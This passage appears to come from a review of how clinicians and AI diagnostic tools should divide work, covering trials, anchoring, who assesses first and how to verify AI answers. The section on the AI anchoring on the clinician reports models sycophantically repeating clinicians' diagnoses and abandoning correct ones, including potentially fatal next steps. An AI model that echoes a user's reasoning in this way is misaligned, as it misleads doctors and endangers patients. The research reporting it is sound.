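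The other two zones best suit tasks where neither the doctor nor the AI is clearly better, and one way to choose between the zones is to look at how much the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap. Suppose a man comes to the emergency department after a fall, and his notes wrongly say that he takes no regular medicines. He actually takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely. The doctor and the AI both rely on the notes and conclude that he can go home without a scan. Their agreement means little because both used the same wrong information. This case needs hybrid review, in which someone checks with the patient or his family instead of relying on the agreement.

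Disagreement resolution suits tasks where the clinician and the AI make different errors, because their agreement is then reassuring and their disagreement is worth spending time on. Suppose a doctor thinks a 71-year-old woman's new headache comes from muscle tension, while the AI suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The doctor can ask whether the patient's jaw hurts when she chews and order blood tests for inflammation, without having to decide whether doctor or AI is the better diagnostician in general.

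Some evidence suggests that physicians and AI models make different errors. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined physicians' lists of possible diagnoses with those of language models. One physician plus one model did better than either alone, and even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, helped. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports a similar pattern for people and image-classifying software. But in both studies the researchers used a formula to combine the answers, while a doctor on a ward has to use judgement.

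### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A clinician and an AI tool each diagnose the same 100 patients.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 65 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong | 20 | 5 |

The clinician alone is right in 75 cases and the AI alone in 85. Both are right in 65 cases, and there the clinician keeps her diagnosis. When both are wrong, the final answer is assumed to be wrong too. In the other 30 cases, exactly one of them is right. If she settles a fraction *p* of these correctly, the final answer is right in 65 + 30*p* cases.

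Consulting the AI beats working alone when 65 + 30*p* exceeds 75, so *p* must be more than 1/3. It beats deferring to the AI only when 65 + 30*p* exceeds 85, so *p* must be more than 2/3. If she settled every split correctly, she would score 95.

Two lazy habits also produce these thresholds. A clinician who always keeps her own answer settles 10 of the 30 splits correctly, so her *p* is 1/3. One who always accepts the AI's answer settles 20 correctly, so her *p* is 2/3. A hospital that measured *p* at 2/3 might therefore credit its clinicians with good judgement when they were only accepting the AI's answers.

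*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites an experiment with 223 physicians and nurses. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were ten times higher when the AI's recommendations were correct, but wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy.

The overlap between the clinician's and the AI's errors affects the final score even if neither becomes more accurate. Suppose the clinician is still right in 75 cases and the AI in 85, but the AI is right in every case that she gets right. Both are right in 75 cases, only the AI is right in 10, and neither is right in 15. The final score is 75 + 10*p*, so even perfect judgement would only match the AI's 85. A hospital that knew only the two accuracy figures couldn't tell this situation from the one in the table.

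In the same example, a clinician who consulted the AI only when in doubt could miss some of its correct answers. If she felt sure of herself in eight of the 20 cases that only the AI got right, she would never ask about them, and her best possible score would fall from 95 to 87.

### Trials of access to a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started much of this debate. In late 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work either with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or with those resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases adapted from real patients. For each case the physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who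 did not know which group a physician was in scored all of these items.

The median scores were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians with only conventional resources, and 92% for the model alone. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored about 2 points higher than those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial found no significant benefit. The researchers tested the model alone by running each case through it three times. It scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

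Sánchez points out that the trial didn't test whether the physicians ignored good advice, or any other explanation for its results, and that those results don't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had refined their prompt before the trial, while the physicians got no training, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used the chatbot once or never. In the terms of the worked example, the physicians' result looks like a *p* only slightly above 1/3, but the comparison is loose because the trial scored reasoning rather than counting correct cases.

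The trial is now mostly of historical interest. Its model is long out of date, and later trials have been more favourable, though not uniformly:

- Physicians' plans for managing patients improved with the same model. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five management cases. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.
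- Students gained far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the rest, and they also did better than the model alone.
- In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that standard advice from a model raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The format of the advice had a large effect.
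- Clinicians in a Stanford-led trial of structured workflows averaged 82% to 85%, against 75% with traditional resources, according to *From Tool to Teammate*.

The size of the gain probably depends on how much the participants could learn from the model. Students facing rare joint diseases could learn a lot, so a rule on when to consult AI based on their results would suit a senior rheumatologist poorly. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* fairly describes the evidence from realistic settings as "limited and mixed".

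### Objections to rules based on accuracy

One objection is that accuracy on written cases may not carry over to patients. In a written case, someone has already interviewed the patient, decided which findings matter and left out the rest. Goh and colleagues made this point and warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without physicians. There is now some evidence from real patients. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, an essay by a physician, cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model did better than experienced doctors at diagnosing actual emergency patients.

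The evidence from Njeri's clinics, run by the Kenyan company Penda Health, also comes from routine care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the automatic checks made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, which measured treatment failure within 14 days. Kenyan family physicians who graded the notes preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool, but the trial found no significant reduction in treatment failure. Such failures are rare in primary care, and one of the researchers told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The results from written cases therefore carried over to clinicians' decisions,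 but nobody knows whether patients became healthier.

A second objection is that hospitals rarely know how accurate the AI or their clinicians are on their own patients. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison et al., 2025) argues that evaluations often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't, so published studies may not help much. A hospital can measure accuracy itself if clinicians write down a diagnosis before consulting the AI. At 20 reviewed consultations a month, the earlier protocol would produce 240 in a year. If clinicians and the AI disagreed as often as in the worked example, about 72 of these would be disagreements, enough to estimate *p* to within about 11 percentage points. That would distinguish 1/3 from 2/3, but it wouldn't show whether clinicians did slightly better or slightly worse than they would by deferring to the AI. The estimate would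 also mix easy tasks with hard ones and leave out patients for whom nobody consulted the AI.

Hospitals with enough resources can use a more careful method. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, then revise it if they wished after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. With the examinations and tests, the assessment didn't rely on the notes alone, which may leave out whatever the health worker missed.

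The third objection is that a rule tied to one model's performance soon goes out of date. A hospital that banned chatbots for diagnosis in 2024 because of Goh and colleagues' study would now have a rule based on a model that few of its doctors use. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) recommends changing the division of work between people and AI as the AI improves, and identifies a "zone of uncertainty" where that division is hardest to decide. A rule can allow for these changes by specifying a test that any tool must pass, instead of naming a particular tool, and by requiring a new test whenever the vendor changes the model.

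Better models are also harder for a clinician to improve on. If the AI in the worked example improved so that only the clinician was right in 5 cases and only the AI was right in 25, she would have to settle more than five in six of these disagreements correctly to do better than always accepting the AI's answer. A clinician who got better results than last year's model by choosing when to overrule it might get worse results than this year's model by doing the same.

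### Routine use or narrow use

People who favour routine consultation can point to Njeri's patient. Clinicians don't know which of their confident diagnoses are wrong, so a tool that checks every visit will catch some mistakes that would be missed if clinicians had to open it themselves. The Kenyan checks cost only 4 cents per patient. Alastair Denniston of the University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, argues that the trial shows AI can fit safely into real clinical work without undermining patients' trust or clinicians' autonomy.

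But routine checks take time and attention. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that in the earlier Penda study the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 25 patients a day, that would add almost an hour and a half. At first, clinicians ignored more than 35% of the critical warnings, and Penda's managers had to coach them and track the warnings they ignored. Reviewers judged that two patients' deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of the opposite problem, that people may stop watching for a system's mistakes when it is rarely wrong.

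Supporters of narrow use point to decisions that have no single right answer. In the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), two physicians describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. Medication with monitoring suited her better because she mostly wanted to avoid a long recovery and be well enough to visit her grandchildren. The physicians estimate that about a quarter of US healthcare spending depends on decisions like this, in which patients' preferences matter. The NDTV essay goes further, describing managing patients in general as the part of medicine where doctors still have the advantage.

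That goes further than the trials support, because GPT-4 helped physicians more clearly with management cases than with diagnosis. But a written case can't show whether a treatment suits a particular person's life, so the physicians' narrower point about preferences still holds.

A group led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel disputes the assumption behind both positions, that a clinician should make the final decision. In a *JAMA* essay summarized by Medical Economics, the group argues that AI alone may soon do better than physicians with AI in some areas of care, and that human review may make the results worse. It cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, in which pairing people with AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but made results worse than AI alone when the AI was better. In the worked example, that would mean a *p* between 1/3 and 2/3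 or lower. The group acknowledges that most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated cases. Two of its four members have financial interests in AI companies.

The American Medical Association takes the opposite view. Its new framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, keeps doctors central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). It also makes physicians responsible for defining which tasks must stay with them, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Physicians know the work best, but they also have an interest in which tasks are reserved for them.

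A hospital can make AI use routine for some purposes and narrow for others. Automatic checks make sense for oversights that clinicians can't notice in their own work, provided someone tracks whether the warnings are right and whether anyone reads them. Questions of preference need a different rule, because an AI tool can supply facts but shouldn't make the decision. A doctor whose patient has early prostate cancer could ask an AI tool how often surgery causes incontinence in men of the patient's age, and then ask the patient how much that would bother him.

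## Who assesses the case first, clinician or AI

A hospital that has decided when its clinicians should consult AI must also decide whether they assess the case before or after seeing the AI's answer. Under a clinician-first rule, a doctor examines the patient and reaches a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and may then revise her diagnosis. Under an AI-first rule, she sees the AI's answer before committing to a diagnosis. Showing a scan together with the AI's marks also counts as AI-first here, because the doctor doesn't have to judge the scan on its own first.

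*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls software a second reader if it switches on after the radiologist has read the scan, and a concurrent reader if its results are available during the reading. Most commercial products are meant for one of these two uses.

### The argument for clinician first

The argument for clinician first has three steps:

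1. The first opinion a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it, which is called anchoring. An AI answer therefore has more influence if it comes early.
2. A clinician who has already formed a view has something to compare the AI's answer with, and a conflict between the two gives her a reason to look again.
3. She will therefore catch more of the AI's mistakes.

Suppose a 58-year-old man has sudden chest pain that spreads to his back, and the AI suggests a heart attack. A doctor who reads this first may go straight to heart tests and blood thinners, which could kill him if he has a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. If she examines him first, she may find that his blood pressure differs between his arms and write down "tear in the aorta". When she then reads the AI's suggestion, she would notice that a heart attack doesn't explain the difference.

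*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) explains the danger of early advice differently. It proposes that a doctor who starts with the AI's answer may never think of the aorta, even if she doesn't trust the AI too much, because people under time pressure can keep only a few possibilities in mind and the AI has already supplied one. This is a theory without new data, but it implies that clinicians should write down at least one alternative as well as their favoured diagnosis, as the earlier protocol for patients who are getting worse already requires.

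Making people judge a case first is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes them think for themselves before they can see or accept advice. Other forms show advice only on request or deliberately delay it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which such steps improved decisions and reduced reliance on AI, but took more time. Most of the research it reviews on how people work with AI used lay participants. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* applies the same reasoning to medical trainees, but its proposal is conceptual and untested.

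Even if all three steps hold, a hospital would need to know the rule's drawbacks, because a clinician who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it against good advice as well as bad.

### Does early advice have more influence?

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that clinicians often follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human colleague. They suggested anchoring as a possible reason. But to show that timing matters, an experiment has to give some people the advice early and others the same advice late.

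Clinicians and AI sometimes make the same mistake independently, so a clinician who matches a wrong AI suggestion may not have been influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares consultations in which physicians saw an AI's suggestions with others in which the software generated suggestions but did not display them. When the suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was displayed and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the matching would probably have happened without the display.

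Fogliato and colleagues tested timing directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists assessed 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray, while others had to record provisional answers before the estimates appeared. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, as expected from the anchoring argument, but they did so whether the AI was right or wrong. They rarely changed a provisional answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which is worrying because that is when it would be most useful.

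Timing made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its estimates early did only marginally better overall because they also accepted its mistakes. Judging first did not lengthen the task.

Results from human radiology differ slightly. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review of AI for lung nodules on CT scans, found two studies that compared consulting the AI after reading the scan with consulting it during the reading. Radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they consulted it afterwards. But this lengthened reporting time, while concurrent reading shortened it, so the review describes concurrent reading as much more feasible in a busy department. The European guide describes the evidence on reading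 order as limited, with varied results.

One small study suggests that seeing AI advice early does not always make physicians more likely to follow it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested a diagnostic AI called PULSE with 11 physicians. Those who worked with it from the start agreed with it less than those who diagnosed first, and were no less accurate. However, the clinician-first group consisted of five specialists and the other group of three specialists and three residents, so differences between the physicians could explain the result. Agreement also doesn't necessarily show influence, since physicians who diagnose first may come to agree with the AI because it is right.

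### Right advice and wrong advice

An experiment can test the rest of the argument only if it scores right and wrong advice separately. Two recent experiments did so, but neither tested clinicians.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied trainee teachers at a Chinese university. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing advice and then gave a final answer, while another saw the advice first. Half of the advice each trainee saw was misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed her work, and the misleading advice treated her silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random.

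| Trainee teachers | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Copied the wrong advice completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 65.2% | 53.5% | 25.8% |
| Saw advice first | 66.2% | 37.3% | 46.8% |

Judging the case before seeing the AI's advice helped trainees a lot when the advice was wrong and made no significant difference when it was right. With wrong advice, trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than that group.

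How strongly the trainees' results support having the clinician assess the case first depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the observed scores, judging first raised trainees' scores by 16.2 points when the AI's advice was wrong and lowered them by 1.0 point when it was right, so it improves the overall score if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the confidence interval for right advice includes a loss of roughly 12 points. If the true loss were that large, judging first would improve the overall score only if the AI were wrong in more than 40% of cases, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that often. The study was not preregistered, and it did not measure why judging first helped.

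In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, which is closer to the accuracy of a useful clinical tool than the 50% in the teaching experiment. The researchers conclude that delaying the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, but that it also increases under-reliance and brings no overall gain.

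Their test of advice on request fits this conclusion fairly well. Participants asked for advice on only 26.5% of the pairs. Compared with always seeing the advice, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and somewhat better, though not significantly, when it was wrong. When they asked, they tended to follow the advice, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

A later experiment that was closer to a clinician-first rule had different results. Participants first judged each pair without the AI, then saw its answer only if it contradicted theirs. They rejected correct advice 41% of the time when it contradicted their first answer. When participants saw correct advice from the start, they rejected it only about 6% of the time, but that figure includes the many pairs they would have got right without it. Overall, judging first led to fewer wrong answers when the AI was right and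 more when it was wrong.

The extra wrong answers arose because people and the AI sometimes made the same mistake. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants judging alone were wrong 26% of the time, and the AI's matching answer gave them no reason to look again. Some who had been right then switched to the AI's wrong answer, which raised the error rate to 38%. When participants saw the wrong advice from the start, the error rate was 28%. Clinicians who judge a case first can compare their answer with the AI's, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both have made.

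When the participants and the AI disagreed, the participants' final answers were correct in about 68% of cases, whereas always accepting the AI's answer would have been correct in 64%. Their *p* (from the earlier worked example) was only just high enough to improve on the AI, and their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.5% for the AI.

### The trial with physicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the physician assess the case first with having the AI do so. The trial included 70 US physicians, almost all of them in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used, and the analysis covered 254 completed cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then compared them with the physician's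 in a table and criticised both.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI and could read its analysis before writing their answers. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and finally kept or revised those answers.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
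| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians did significantly better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they or the AI assessed the case first. The adjusted score was 3.0 points higher when the AI went first, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22).

Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, were 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These parts were worth four marks per case, so the difference is about a third of a mark. This was a secondary result, and the researchers used a simpler test that did not adjust for differences among physicians or among cases. Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they went first, but this difference was not statistically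 significant.

The physicians who assessed the case first still used the AI's input. Their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, rarely changed their minds, perhaps because the X-ray tool gave only probabilities and flags, while GPT-4's criticisms came with explanations.

This is good evidence that physicians can benefit from AI in either order, but it provides little evidence about automation bias. The researchers did not add errors to the AI's output, and the AI alone scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, so a physician who followed it uncritically would usually have scored better. A trial like this favours consulting the AI first, and could do so even if that order made physicians much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

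The 75% baseline also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from the clinician-first group's answers before they saw the AI. Their improvement to 82% may partly reflect a second look at the case. Nobody knows how the AI-first group would have scored alone. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people, so a few strong sessions could have skewed the comparison. They also planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, not 3.

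The groups differed in more than order. Clinicians who assessed the case first were meant to see the comparison table automatically, but the AI failed to produce it in 10% of their cases. For the other group, the table was optional. The study also used written cases, which cannot measure whether a doctor on a ward may ask the patient different questions after reading the AI's answer first.

### The AI anchors on the clinician

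Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem when clinicians assessed the case first. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the AI together with the case, and the AI often repeated those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently first.

The researchers checked 58 encounters, 29 from each group. In the clinician-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the researchers compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists the AI had written without seeing any physician's answers, all three appeared only 3% of the time. For next steps, the overlap was complete 52% of the time when the AI had seen the physician's answers and 24% when it had not. The check covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers planned it after seeing the transcripts, but the gap in diagnoses is too large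 to dismiss.

A doctor in this position mistakes an answer partly based on her own for an independent second opinion. If she is wrong, the AI's agreement makes her more confident in the mistake. The trial therefore didn't test the best version of the clinician-first approach, since the AI's advice would probably have been more useful if the AI hadn't received the physicians' answers.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* by testing 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. They gave each model a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The expert's reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to list the correct diagnosis, and the misleading reasoning made them 5.4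 points less likely. Part of the gain came from models repeating the correct diagnosis from the expert's list.

The effect varied greatly between models. Misleading reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by almost nothing. GPT-4o, which is related to the model in the physicians' trial, also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%. Stronger models may therefore reduce the problem, but a clinician using a hospital's built-in assistant may not know which model it runs on.

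### Record a view, but withhold it from the AI

Clinicians can avoid both kinds of anchoring by forming a view before they see the AI's answer and keeping that view out of the question. The resident with the breathless patient could do this in four steps:

1. Write down your view, as the earlier protocol requires.
2. Give the AI the findings and ask an open question, such as "What could explain this?" Don't name a diagnosis.
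3. Compare the AI's answer with what you wrote.
4. Only then tell the AI your view, if you want it to argue against it.

The clinician's question would include the patient's recent hip replacement, vital signs and examination findings. If she instead asked how to treat his chest infection, she would be giving the AI her diagnosis, and it might never mention a clot.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* similarly proposes asking a neutral question and recording both independent judgements before anyone shares a diagnosis, but presents this as an untested idea. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's own list before entering any human reasoning, at least for models that conform easily. The doctor can still assess the case first if she writes down her view without typing it into the chatbot.

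An AI tool built into the patient record makes this harder. If it reads the latest notes, it will also read the line the resident has just written. The hospital would have to give her a field that the tool can't read until it has answered. Older notes would need attention too, since a colleague's diagnosis from that morning could influence the AI in the same way. If a tool can't exclude the notes, telling it that the clinician is unsure may help. In the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of expert input.

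A doctor loses little by withholding a correct diagnosis from the AI at first, even though it is useful information. She gains little from hearing it repeated, and she can still share it in step 4. After that, she shouldn't treat the AI's response as another independent opinion. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction in only about a quarter of cases.

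The rule that the clinician assesses the case first can't apply everywhere. A sepsis alert arrives before the doctor has thought about sepsis, and software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy is useful because it works while the doctor is looking. For stored images, a hospital could hide the AI's marks until the radiologist has saved a first reading. Hospitals can use other aids, such as a display of the AI's confidence or a reminder of who is responsible when the two disagree, whether the clinician or the AI goes first.

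For most diagnostic questions, having the clinician assess the case first is a reasonable default, though no trial has yet shown that this order helps physicians catch seeded errors. It also produces the initial clinician diagnoses that a hospital needs for the monthly review described earlier. Having the AI go first may be better for tasks where it is much more accurate than the clinicians, because rejecting good advice then does more harm than accepting bad advice.

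### What patients think of the order

Patients may also care whether the doctor or the AI assesses the case first. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of the retina, and in others it suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, participants trusted the doctor's decisions slightly less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00 against 5.37 on a seven-point scale).

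The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Trust was lower for the diagnostic AI when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but the difference was not significant when the doctor first assessed the images independently. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong AI answer would bias the doctor, the same concern that motivates the clinician-first rule.

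The order in which the doctor and the AI assessed the case had no significant effect on whether participants said they would follow the doctor's advice, and the participants were imagining an eye consultation rather than attending one. A doctor who wants patients to trust her more for looking first would also have to let them know that she did, because they can't tell from the diagnosis.

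## Checking the AI's answer

Most hospital policies require clinicians to verify AI answers, but "verify" can mean anything from rereading the answer to asking a colleague to examine the patient. These checks catch different errors, and there are some errors that none of them catch.

### Four ways to verify

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has pain when she urinates, and her doctor asks an AI tool which antibiotic to prescribe. It recommends trimethoprim, a common choice for bladder infections, and cites a guideline. But the woman takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and the two drugs together can keep her bone marrow from making enough blood cells. The doctor could check the answer in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

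1. Read the answer for plausibility. This takes seconds and would catch a dose of 2,000 mg instead of 200 mg. It misses the danger from methotrexate, because trimethoprim is a perfectly plausible answer.
2. Open the cited source. This catches an invented reference, or a guideline that recommends three days of treatment where the AI wrote fourteen. It misses advice that suits most people with a bladder infection but could kill this one.
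3. Compare the answer with the patient's findings and record. The doctor sees methotrexate on the medication list and chooses another antibiotic. But if an arthritis clinic prescribes the methotrexate and nobody has added it to the list, she will miss it.
4. Get an independent second opinion. A pharmacist who asks the woman what she takes at home will hear about her weekly methotrexate tablets. A colleague who only reads the same incomplete list will not.

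A second opinion is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Pasting the answer into another chatbot and asking whether it is correct is a weak check, because the second model gets the same incomplete facts, plus a suggested answer.

A supporting citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a language model. Using the model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Three physicians rated whether the model's citations supported its answers. When participants were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When participants were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation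 and 35% of the time with one.

The supported and unsupported answers came from different questions, so something besides the citation may partly explain these differences. Still, a doctor who opens the trimethoprim guideline and finds exactly what the AI described may feel she has confirmed the prescription.

### What the answer leaves out

Suppose the woman also has a fever and pain in her side, which suggest that the infection has reached her kidneys. The doctor asked only about a bladder infection, and the AI's answer doesn't mention the kidneys. Rereading the answer or opening the guideline won't reveal this omission, because both checks start from what the AI wrote.

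*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, describes the same difficulty with notes. Clinicians have to detect omissions and changes of emphasis that aren't always apparent from the text. A scribe's note may read smoothly even though it omits a patient's remark that her chest hurts when she climbs stairs.

A doctor can find some omissions in an AI's answer by listing the patient's abnormal findings and crossing off each one the answer accounts for. If a fever and pain in the side are left over, for example, she has to explain them. This method doesn't help when the software fails to raise an alert. Only routine examinations and observations, done whether or not there has been an alert, can catch that error.

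### Do explanations help?

Many AI tools give reasons for their answers, which ought to make bad answers easier to spot. The best-known test of this idea used image software rather than chatbots. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

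Standard predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points over the baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which exposed the model's flaw. A clinician who noticed this could have concluded that the model was reacting to the patient's age and ignored its prediction. But that takes time and some understanding of how image software goes wrong.

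Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, but it isn't clear that this works better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

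Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence reasonably well. In one of these, clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, explanations had less consistent effects than the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior views of AI.

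An explanation is probably most useful when it contains a claim the clinician can check on the patient. If she reads "A clot is likely because the left calf is swollen," she can examine the calf. With "The overall picture is most consistent with a clot," she can only agree or disagree.

### The argument against relying on vigilance

Even a clinician who knows how to check an answer may not keep doing it. In a *JAMA* commentary, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against depending on people's watchfulness to make AI safe, and suggested ways to design systems that support it. The general argument, parts of which also appear in a brief from AHRQ, has three premises:

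1. Errors are rare. A tool worth using is right most of the time, so a clinician may check dozens of sound answers before she meets a wrong one.
2. Attention fades. People monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails, an effect called vigilance decrement.
3. Checking costs the time that the tool was meant to save. Clinicians who want that time back have a reason to check less.

If these premises are true, clinicians' vigilance cannot be the main safeguard, because it will be weakest when the AI gives a bad answer after a long run of good ones.

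Rejecting an answer can also be more trouble than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all still recommend that clinicians review AI output.

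In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI tool stops working. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had scored 96% in validation, but it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

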